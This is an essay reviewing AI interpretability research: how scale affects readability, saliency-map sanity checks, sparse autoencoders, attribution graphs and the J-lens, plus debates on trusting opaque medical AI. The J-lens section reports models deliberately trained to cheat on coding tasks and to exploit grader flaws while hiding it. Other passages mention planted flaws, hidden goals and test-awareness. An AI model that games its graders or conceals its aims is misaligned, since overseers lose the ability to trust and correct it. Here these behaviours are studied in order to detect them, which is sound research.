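A bigger network could plausibly be easier or harder to explain. *Toy Models of Superposition* attributed ambiguous neurons to networks having too few neurons to give each feature its own, so a bigger network might have enough to separate more features. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this idea in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of language-model research, mentions the opposite hypothesis, that a bigger network learns so many more features that they have to share neurons even more.

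Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine image-recognition models. The smallest, GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million weights, and the largest has 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model, where a unit is a neuron or a group of neurons that detect the same feature in different parts of the image. They showed volunteers nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, and asked which of two new images would activate it more. Someone who can tell what the unit responds to should get this right, while guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

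Volunteers who saw real photographs were right about 80% of the time for every model. Neither more weights nor more training images helped, and most of the differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. When the volunteers saw artificial images that a program had generated to activate the unit, they scored lower on more accurate models. The result for artificial images is less secure because other researchers had developed the technique mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues did, however, adjust its settings for each model.

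The models' accuracy on a standard test ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people did not get correspondingly worse at reading single units from photographs as accuracy rose. That is some evidence against a steep trade-off. But the 80% score came from the easiest version of the task, which used the most extreme images, and scores dropped sharply when the researchers used less extreme ones. Even if each unit stays equally readable, a network with more units takes longer to read. All nine models are also very small by current standards.

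There is less direct evidence for language models. *Not All Attention Is Equal* lists several reasons to expect that models with 70 billion weights or more will be harder to explain. Features may be crowded together, components in different layers can combine in many more ways, and each word of output depends on many components at once, so it is harder to tell which were responsible. This is an expectation, drawn mostly from detailed research on small or medium-sized models.

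One small result suggests that increasing a model's size doesn't always make its features harder to find. *SAIF* (2025) studied how language models follow instructions using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that try to untangle a model's overlapping features. For a model with two billion weights, an autoencoder with room for about 16,000 features found almost nothing readable, while one with room for 65,000 did well. For models with eight or nine billion weights, even the smallest autoencoder found readable features. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because it comes from one method on one kind of task.

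### Building larger models to be readable

These networks were all trained for accuracy alone. Some researchers also train for a readable structure, and their results on scale are more encouraging.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The researchers looked for circuits, the smallest parts of the network that could still do a given simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

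Removing more connections from a network of a given size made it easier to read but worse at predicting text. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, however, made it both more capable and easier to read. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, such sparse models are still hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they need much more computing power to train than ordinary ones.

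In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs scaled an interpretable model to eight billion weights. Their model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of labelled concepts near its output. The company collected more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained the model to predict which of them apply to a text. Each concept then adds to or subtracts from the score of every possible word. Suppose the model has to complete "The river burst its ____". The score for "banks" might be 2.1 from the concept of rivers, 0.4 from flooding, −0.3 from finance and 0.5 from a remainder with no label, for a total of 2.7. The sum is exact, and an engineer who wants less about finance in the output can turn that concept down.

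Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made the models slightly worse, but this gap didn't grow as computing power increased. The larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the unlabelled remainder. Steerling-8B's average score on standard tests was within about 10% of the scores of other models its size, which had been trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

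This is the most direct evidence so far that a stronger language model need not be harder to explain, but it covers only part of the model. The concept layer has about 4% of the weights. An ordinary transformer does most of the computation before that layer, including identifying that the sentence is about rivers. The explanation therefore starts from the concepts and can't show how the network arrived at them, much as the sparrow network can't show why two heads are similar. Guide Labs designed both the model and the measures of readability, and the largest current models have far more than eight billion weights.

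### Does a more powerful model explain less about the world?

People might learn little about a subject even from a model they could read completely. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that opacity does less to stop scientists from learning from a model than what she called link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents.

A network that detected skin cancer from photographs of moles could help doctors learn more about which features matter, because they already have good evidence that a mole's colour and outline are connected with cancer. If another network detected it equally well from handwriting samples, doctors would not know how to interpret its success, even if the two networks had the same number of weights and were equally opaque.

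Even a simple model that anyone can read may not show which variables matter in the world. Breiman warned that when people fit an equation to data, their conclusions are about the equation's mechanism, not nature's. He gave three equations, each with five variables, whose errors were within 1% of each other even though they used almost entirely different variables. Rudin likewise says that a model can be interpretable without describing causes. For example, past offences help predict future ones but don't cause them.

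Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, develop this into an argument about what explanation tools can give scientists. They argue that an explanation of how a model makes its predictions need not describe how the phenomenon itself works, however accurate the model and however faithful the explanation, and they give three cases.

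In one study, researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. An explanation tool showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that tell left from right on the film. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which marked their films differently. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanation accurately reflected what the networks relied on, but it presented the markers in the same way as the cloudy patches in the lungs. The researchers needed some knowledge of X-rays to tell which of the two was related to disease.

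Oh and Jin's second case is harder to detect. Suppose sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones in every hospital anyone can test. A network that relies on posture will then make exactly the same predictions as one that relies on the lungs, and testing in more hospitals won't distinguish them. Someone would have to break the link between posture and illness, for instance by X-raying every patient in the same position.

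In the third case, the model is right about every possible input and uses no misleading feature, but it may still work differently from the thing it predicts. The network that added numbers on circles, for example, gives the same answers to all 12,769 questions as a clerk doing the sums on paper would. Nanda and colleagues' account of the network is faithful and well tested, but it would be badly wrong as an account of how the clerk adds.

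One possible reply is to restrict the model in advance so that it can only work in ways that match the known causes of the phenomenon. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model could describe the world correctly. But the scientist would have built that knowledge into the model, not learned it from the model's accuracy.

Their argument seems right, but it gives no reason to prefer weaker models. A readable scorecard can rely on a patient's posture as easily as a network can. Greater accuracy helps a little if it holds up at new hospitals, because each one rules out any misleading feature that fails there. A model that also predicted what happens when doctors deliberately change a patient's position would rule out more.

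Oh and Jin also allow a more modest use of explanations. Sullivan distinguishes between explaining how something could work and explaining how it actually does. A faithful account of an accurate network can suggest a possible explanation, if scientists have some independent reason to take it seriously. They can then test it, as the mathematicians who studied knots did with their conjecture.

How much scientists can learn from a network then depends largely on what they already know about its subject. Doboszewski and Elder cite the philosopher Helen Meskhidze, who studied cosmologists using machine learning alongside simulations of how matter clumps together under gravity. She argues that the networks, though opaque, add to the cosmologists' understanding of the universe because the simulations already contain the physics that matters for how large structures form.

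## How much can tools for explaining networks recover?

Oh and Jin assumed a faithful explanation in order to ask what scientists could learn from it. In practice it is hard to know whether an explanation is faithful. Most tools work post hoc, meaning that a separate method explains the network's output after the network has produced it. Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that there is usually no known correct explanation to compare the tool's explanation with. They also describe a trade-off between faithfulness and ease of understanding. The most faithful explanation of a network is a complete description of it, but nobody can take that in, and any simpler version leaves out something the network does. Researchers therefore have to test their tools indirectly.

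### Scoring the inputs

The simplest tools score how much each input mattered to the network's output. For an image, the scores form a second picture, called a saliency map, in which the highest-scoring pixels are brightest.

One way to get the scores is to calculate slopes, as in training, but for pixels instead of weights. The resulting gradient map shows, for each pixel, how much the score for "2" would change if that pixel got slightly darker. For a single neuron with weights of 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3, the map is those three weights, as long as the neuron is on. A variant multiplies each slope by its input. With inputs of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, this gives 0.45, −0.12 and 0.24, the amounts each input added to the neuron's total.

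Multiplying by the input gives every blank pixel a score of zero, whatever the weights are, because the cheque reader represents blank paper as zero. The map will therefore tend to look like the digit on the cheque even if the network has learned nothing. It also can't show whether blank space affected the result, although the gaps in a 2 distinguish it from an 8.

SHAP, a popular method for tables of data, uses a formula devised for dividing a payout among people who earned it together. Suppose a bank's model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 20% and one applicant's risk at 60%. Given only this applicant's debts, the model would predict 30%, and given only the income, it would predict 40%. Adding the debts first raises the risk by 10 points, and the income then raises it by 30. Adding the income first raises the risk by 20 points, and the debts then raise it by another 20.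 SHAP averages over the two orders, so the debts get 15 points and the income 25, which add up to the 40-point difference. An image with 784 pixels has far too many possible orders to try, so programs estimate the averages.

SHAP scores add up, but they can hide how the model combines its inputs. Suppose a lenient bank refuses only people who have both a missed payment and a low income, while a strict bank refuses anyone who has either. Both banks refuse an applicant with both problems. If SHAP compares this applicant with one who has neither problem, it attributes half of the refusal to each problem at both banks. But the applicant could get a loan from the lenient bank by fixing either problem, and would have to fix both to get one from the strict bank. Schuster and Boge say that SHAP scores do not generally establish causes, though they can suggest possible causes to confirm by experiment.

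### Testing saliency maps on scrambled networks

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is lost. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods this way. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and compared the maps before and after.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | What happened to the map |
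|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope for that pixel | It changed |
| GradCAM | Slopes at a late layer that keeps the image's layout | It changed |
| Gradient × input | The slope times the pixel's value | The outline stayed, but positive and negative scores got mixed up |
| Integrated gradients | The average slope as the image fades in from blank, times the pixel's value | The same as for gradient × input |
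| Guided backpropagation | Slopes, with negative values set to zero at each layer on the way back | It hardly changed |

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could only do this by memorising, and on new images it did no better than guessing. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. They compare shuffling the labels to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation of a diagnosis stays the same afterwards, it did not depend on the link between the scan and the disease.

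They also found that guided backpropagation's maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using the network. People find such maps convincing because they expect a network that recognises birds to rely on a bird's outline. With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several layers of the network, even though the correlation between the old and new scores, with their signs included, had dropped to about zero.

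*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) complicates this result. In its experiments, each image contained a shape and a digit, and different networks learned to name one or the other. Guided backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted whichever object determined the label and its maps differed from those for a random network. When an image has only one object, there isn't much else to highlight, so a method may fail the 2018 test partly because the task is too simple. But the two-object test is also fairly easy, since a method can pass it by finding the right object without showing what about the object mattered.

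Another possible check is whether several methods agree. Schuster and Boge warn that the methods could all be wrong in the same way, and the five in the table all start from slopes. Schuster and Boge propose comparing methods only after checking that each one gives consistent explanations in closely related cases. The best evidence comes from changing the input and seeing what happens, as the researchers did when they swapped the left and right markers on chest X-rays.

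### Splitting a layer into features

A score for each word of the prompt reveals little about what a language model does with those words. Sparse autoencoders are more ambitious and are designed to undo superposition. To build one, researchers run a model on a lot of text and record the neuron values at one layer. They then train a separate network to turn those values into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the original values from the list. Each number on the list is a candidate feature. A person or another language model reads the passages where the number is highest and labels the feature, for example "flooding".

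Roughly, training minimises

error in rebuilding the neuron values + λ × total strength of the features used

where λ is the price of using features. The two-neuron network that stored five features as a pentagon shows how this works, and how it can go wrong. When features A and C were both present, the neurons had the values (0.19, 0.59), exactly as they would for feature B at 0.62 strength. Both readings rebuild the values perfectly. But A and C together cost 2λ, while B costs only 0.62λ, so the autoencoder will report B. This is a good bet if features rarely occur together, but in this case it is wrong.

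The features an autoencoder finds can be readable and still miss much of what the network does. So researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether such features were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in people's messages to a chatbot. They compared detectors built from the features with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's neuron values, with the weights fitted to labelled examples, and is about as simple as the formula for house prices. The team had expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of messages. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the autoencoders did worse than the probes, and that the team was giving basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

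In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions where autoencoders might have an advantage, such as very little data, wrong labels, or new cases unlike those in training, but found no consistent one. Simple methods also gave similar results in finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, where autoencoders had seemed promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being fooled several times by encouraging results that disappeared once they compared autoencoders with a strong enough method.

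The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed what these tests show. He argued that even if an autoencoder split a layer perfectly into concepts people understand, a detector based on a few of them might not do better on new cases. Another commenter suggested that a network's concept of harm might differ slightly from the researchers' labels. An autoencoder that found the network's concept would then perform worse than a probe fitted to the labels, even though it described the network more accurately. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that his view rested on several failures and that such a clear gap suggested the autoencoders weren't finding the right concepts.

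Marks seems right about what a probe can do. Someone has to decide in advance what to look for and collect labelled examples, and even an accurate probe may pick up information that the network never uses. Autoencoders can turn up features nobody was looking for, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind still recommends them for this purpose. Researchers have used them to uncover a hidden goal that others had trained into a model, and to find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place. But the tests are strong evidence against the original hope that autoencoders would produce a complete and accurate list of a network's concepts.

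### Tracing one answer

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. Attribution graphs try to show this for a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied them to one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method works roughly like this:

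1. Researchers train a large set of sparse features to reproduce what the model's layers of neurons compute. This gives them a more readable copy of the model.
2. They run the prompt through both. Wherever the copy is off, they add a correction, so that it ends up with the same answer.
3. They hold fixed the part of the calculation that determines which earlier words the model draws on at each point. Each feature's effect on a later one is then its strength times a fixed number, and the effects add up.
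4. They remove the weak links, group similar features by hand, and draw the rest as a diagram.

In the diagram for Dallas, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the swap should not have had this effect.

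Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. That fraction measures how often the researchers were satisfied, on prompts they had picked, not how faithful the graphs are. The corrections in step 2 are also a problem, because they stand for parts of the calculation that nobody has explained. Google DeepMind reports that dictionary methods of this kind have significant errors that show "no signs of going away".

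Interventions can mislead too. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, which DeepMind calls self-repair. Suppose a part contributes 10 points to an answer's score, and later parts make up 8 of them when researchers disable it. The score will fall by only 2 points, so the part will appear to have contributed only 2.

### Words a model is disposed to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a less compute-intensive tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. At any point in a text, the lens lists the words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to output, immediately or later.

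A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each word it reads, and every layer adds to that list. The researchers take a thousand samples of text and calculate how a small change to the list at a given layer would change the final layer, at that word and at later ones. They average these slopes, so that what remains is the usual effect of the change and not its effect in any one text. Apart from some rescaling, the lens is then

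word scores = output weights × average slopes × current numbers

and the words with the highest scores form the readout.

For example, a user tells the model that they took some Tylenol and that their pain is gone. At the word "is", before the user has asked anything, the readout contains "safe" if the dose was 1,000 mg, and "dangerous" and "WARNING" if it was 8,000 mg. Before the model was trained as an assistant, its readout contained no such warning.

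The researchers also changed the numbers to test whether the words in the readout affected the model's behaviour. While the model was processing a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then answered that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but when left to continue the text, it still wrote in Spanish. The readout therefore captured how the model answered questions about the language, but not what determined the language it wrote in.

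Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Gurnee's team gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as one for a program to check credit-card numbers, and made its reply start with "I". Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were prominent in its readout but rarely in a normal model's. Another model had learned to exploit flaws in the programs that graded its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared for a comparison model, and an older version of the lens did not show them.

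In both experiments, the researchers knew what had gone wrong and which words to count. An auditor who did not know would have seen "reward" and "bias" among about two dozen words such as "chat" and "assistant", and might not have realized that those two mattered.

Anthropic published the paper alongside comments from outside experts, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of the experts, Nanda, had reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, and was convinced that the lens gives access to a kind of working memory. He expected it to be good for suggesting explanations but less good for confirming them, with many false alarms. He also noted that it finds the intermediate results a model stores but reveals little about how the model computed them.

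The lens leaves most of a model unexplained. The part it reads accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any layer, according to the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. Anthropic found that a model with that part blocked could still write fluently and recall simple facts, but lost its more complex reasoning. The basic version of the lens can only name concepts that have a single-word label in the model's vocabulary. It also doesn't show how the concepts are related, so a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" could mean that the model has worked out that spiders have eight legs or that it is checking somebody's claim that they do.

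### What should researchers aim for?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network do and how they combine to produce its outputs. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for putting much more effort into this work. He thought AI systems would soon be so important to the economy and national security that it would be unacceptable for people not to know how they work. He also argued that some dangers, such as a model that deceives its users, are hard to confirm or rule out from behaviour alone. His goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems with models by 2027.

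As a sign of progress, Amodei cited an exercise in which several teams, some using interpretability tools, found a flaw that Anthropic researchers had planted in a model. Marks, who worked on the exercise, later said that searching the model's training data by meaning was also a good method. This makes the exercise weaker evidence that people need to look inside the model, but it doesn't refute Amodei, since an auditor may not have access to the training data.

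Hendrycks and Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that years of work had produced little insight into how AI systems behave. They blamed the assumption that a complex system can be reduced to a few mechanisms. A large model can take up a terabyte, and they doubted that anyone could compress it into an explanation short enough to understand without losing what matters. They preferred to work from the top down, by finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept and learning to control them.

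Like Hinton's argument from missing rules, their argument from compression fails to account for explanations that are long but orderly. Their argument from the track record is stronger, because researchers still can't fully explain ARC's 432-weight network, and the people who developed attribution graphs were satisfied with them only a quarter of the time.

Nanda's position is closer to theirs than his job might suggest. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he called himself a convert to probes, which he described as simple, boring and effective. According to his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". DeepMind thinks nearly complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach, partly because of superposition, self-repair and the errors in dictionary methods. It adds that models now work through long conversations and use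 outside tools, so there is much more to explain than a single pass through a network. Models designed to be readable have made some progress, but the team sees no sign that they will become cheap enough to compete with the most advanced ones.

But Nanda's team doesn't think interpretability needs to be complete to be useful. They want researchers to choose a practical task, try the simplest methods first, and measure whether looking inside the model helps. Their example is an attempt by Anthropic researchers to suppress a model's recognition that it was being tested. No method, including sparse autoencoders, beat using a single direction calculated from one pair of contrasting prompts. The researchers understood very little else about how the model worked.

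Marks likewise thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. He sees most of its value in cases where people know what a model might be doing wrong but can't collect the data to correct it. In one experiment, a network was supposed to infer people's professions from their biographies but relied partly on gender. His team identified the network's gender-related features and removed them, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepts this as a reason to be less confident that removing features will work on harder problems.

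Amodei's deadline is close. Nanda wrote in his comments on the J-lens that he did not expect it to reliably flag everything important, and that basically no existing interpretability technique does.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Users of an AI system usually see much simpler explanations than researchers do, such as a heat map or a few highlighted words. If these explanations help, users should accept more of the system's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones.

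Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations improve the decisions people make with AI help in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

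In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues report a similar experiment with 457 American clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw predictions from a fairly accurate model for some patients, and for others from a model with a systematic bias, such as overdiagnosing pneumonia in people aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of what the model relied on.

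| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy of their diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, and the heat maps recovered only about two of those, which could easily be due to chance. The heat maps should have helped, because they could show the model relying on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, but most clinicians apparently didn't notice this or didn't know what to make of it.

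Explanations can help more when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Across five experiments with 731 participants, people relied less on its wrong answers when checking them took less effort or when more money was at stake. In a hard maze, following a highlighted path to see if it crosses a wall is much quicker than searching for a path from scratch. A heat map on an X-ray doesn't save a doctor work in this way, because the doctor still has to interpret the film to know whether the diagnosis is right.

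Babic, Gerke and colleagues had warned against explanations like these in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They were mainly concerned with tools that fit a simple model to an opaque model's outputs and present the simple one as the explanation. The simple model can't match the opaque one perfectly, since it could then replace it, so the explanation may not show how the opaque model reached its output. Babic and colleagues call what doctors get from it "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the system works. Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a very different explanation. If a device makes a mistake, investigators who follow the explanation may look for the cause in the wrong place.

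The article offered an argument without an experiment, but Jabbour and colleagues' results support its claim that explanations do little to protect doctors from a faulty system. Those results don't show that explanations do harm, since accuracy was slightly higher with heat maps in both conditions. Babic and colleagues also accept that researchers can use approximate explanations to form hypotheses and then test them, much as Nanda recommends using the J-lens, but a doctor with a patient waiting has no time to do this.

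They suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes. This requires no theory of the network, and it can reveal things that scores don't show. An applicant turned down for a missed payment and a low income could resubmit the form without the missed payment and find out immediately whether the bank was the lenient one or the strict one.

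## What is the case for trusting a system on its performance?

Since explanation tools recover only part of what a network does, a hospital that wants to use a network must either wait for better tools or judge it by its results. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine should usually judge networks by their results. Hinton bases his version of this view on what networks and people are like, while London starts from how little doctors know about why their treatments work.

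### London's argument from medicine

People have expected experts to explain themselves since the ancient Greeks, and in some fields experts can. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will stand, because engineers have detailed and accurate models of loads and materials. London thinks medicine is different, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. An expert's explanation is a good reason for trust when it draws on sound knowledge of causes.
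2. In medicine, that knowledge is often missing or wrong.
3. A careful trial can show that a treatment works even if nobody knows why, and its result is often more secure than the theory behind the treatment.
4. Choosing a less accurate system harms patients, because it misses more disease or sends more healthy people for tests.
5. So where people know little about causes, they should prefer the system with the best tested accuracy, whether or not anyone can explain it.

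London supports the second and third premises with cases from medical history. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century and still aren't sure why it helps.

In other cases, doctors were misled by a convincing theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. It took a series of trials to show that this was false. Researchers also expected large doses of vitamins to protect people from cancer. In one trial, they gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because more people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying than in the comparison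 group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually have some theory of why they should work.

The mastectomy and vitamin cases support London's view better than aspirin does, because they show that a plausible explanation can make people confident in something harmful. Aspirin shows that doctors can use a treatment well without knowing its mechanism, but those doctors had long experience of its doses and side effects. Aspirin is also the same molecule in every hospital, while a network's accuracy may depend on which scanner the hospital owns. A doctor could reasonably accept aspirin on its record and still want more evidence about a new network.

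London also argues that readable models offer less than people expect. He mentions a model that treated a negative cocaine test as a sign that a patient was more likely to return to hospital. A doctor who knows this still doesn't know how the test is related to readmission, or what to change to keep the patient well. This is a fair point about learning causes from a model, and Oh and Jin make a similar one. But people also use readable models to find mistakes, as the engineers in New York did when they spotted errors in Rudin's manhole data, and London's premises don't count against that use.

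His conclusion covers only fields where people know little about causes. It would not justify replacing an engineer's well-understood calculation with a network.

### What London requires of a test

London doesn't think a high score on a test set is enough. He sets four conditions, which would apply as follows to a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina.

- **A specified task.** Regulators approve the network for diabetic eye disease only, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. London thinks a well-known model that rated asthmatics as low-risk pneumonia patients shows the need for this condition, and not for readable models.
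- **Varied data.** Developers test it on photographs from many kinds of clinics and look for the point where it breaks down, perhaps with older cameras or cloudy eyes.
- **Prospective trials.** Researchers try it on new patients, compare it with current care, and measure something that matters to patients, such as how many lose their sight.
- **Continued audit.** The clinic keeps checking its accuracy, because cameras and patients change.

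Few systems met this standard when London wrote. Three years later, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) still noted a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical AI systems had improved patients' health. So London's argument, with its conditions, is also a reason to distrust many opaque systems.

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, had defended a similar view in a debate at a machine-learning conference in December 2017, where his opponents included Caruana (NeurIPS, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana*, 2017). LeCun argued that interpretability wasn't necessary and that testing was what mattered in the end. He compared AI systems to drugs, which researchers try out in stages and withdraw if too many patients die. Caruana replied that people may notice some faults only if they can read the model. LeCun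 granted that testers have to be careful, but that concession doesn't fully answer Caruana, since a careful tester still has to think of the right test.

LeCun has kept to this position. In a later conversation with the cardiologist Eric Topol, reported in Nabla's *AI in Healthcare*, he said that the answer was testing and clinical trials more than explainability. After another speaker at the 2017 conference compared machine learning to alchemy, LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that engineers have almost always built working devices before anyone had a theory of them. That is a good reason to keep building networks that nobody understands yet, but it doesn't justify relying on any particular one.

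### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020, Hinton asked his Twitter followers to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He then asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay on medical evidence, quotes a reply from the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who asked about the other 10%. She suggested that the AI surgeon might have been trained mostly on data from white men and might do worse for women and Black patients. The made-up figures below show how it could do worse for these patients and still have the better average.

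| Patients | Cured by the AI surgeon | Cured by the human surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| The 80% who resemble the training cases | 95% | 80% |
| The 20% who don't | 70% | 80% |
| All patients | 90% | 80% |

Someone in the second group should choose the human, even though Hinton's figures are correct.

Even the overall figures take some work to establish. If each surgeon has operated on ten patients and the AI system has cured nine while the human has cured eight, the difference means almost nothing. The usual standard for a trial is a 5% chance of finding a difference when there isn't one, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. The number of patients needed in each group is then about

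7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two cure rates and 7.85 comes from the two chances. For rates of 0.9 and 0.8, this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 200 patients for each surgeon.

A trial of that size would probably miss the problem in the table. Only 40 patients in each group would be unlike the training cases. The AI surgeon would cure about 28 of its 40 and the human about 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the same formula, detecting a difference between cure rates of 70% and 80% takes about 290 such patients for each surgeon. If they make up a fifth of all patients, the trial needs roughly 1,450 people in each group.

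In the essay, the choice between the two surgeons also depends on how far their failures overlap. If both fail on the most severe cases and the AI system cures more of them, everyone should choose the AI system. But if the AI system fails on unusual tumours and the human on small ones, a hospital could send large, unusual tumours to the human and the rest to the AI system, and might cure more than 90% of patients. If the failures were unrelated, both surgeons would fail on only 2% of patients (10% of 20%), so a hospital that could always predict each surgeon's failures would cure the other 98%.

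The human figure is also an average across many surgical teams, some of which may do better than 90%. Others may have taken on the hardest cases, so their results would understate their skill. The AI system is in effect the same surgeon in every operation, so researchers may find it easier to learn which patients it fails.

None of this is a reason to ban the AI surgeon. According to the essay, the AI system is still the better choice for a patient who knows only the two averages. But Hinton offered a choice between accepting the system and outlawing it, while a patient would mostly want to know which cases it should handle. Researchers can learn much of this from results alone if they collect enough of them and sort them by type of patient.

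### When does a record justify belief?

London and Hinton both assume that past results can justify belief in the next one. Computational reliabilism is a theory of when they do. Durán and Formanek developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), starting from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. They argue that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even if nobody can follow how the simulation produced it.

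Reliability in this sense is a tendency to be right, and a good record is only evidence of it. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup is more likely to be followed by another if it came from a reliable machine than if an unreliable one made it by luck. Someone who has tasted only one cup can't tell which machine made it.

Goldman's theory doesn't require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do ask researchers for reasons to think so, and describe four sources of them:

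- checks that the program carries out its mathematics correctly and that its results match measurements
- checks that different models give the same result, so that it doesn't come from a quirk in one of them
- the past successes and failures of the methods used to build the program
- the judgement of experts, which they consider weak on its own.

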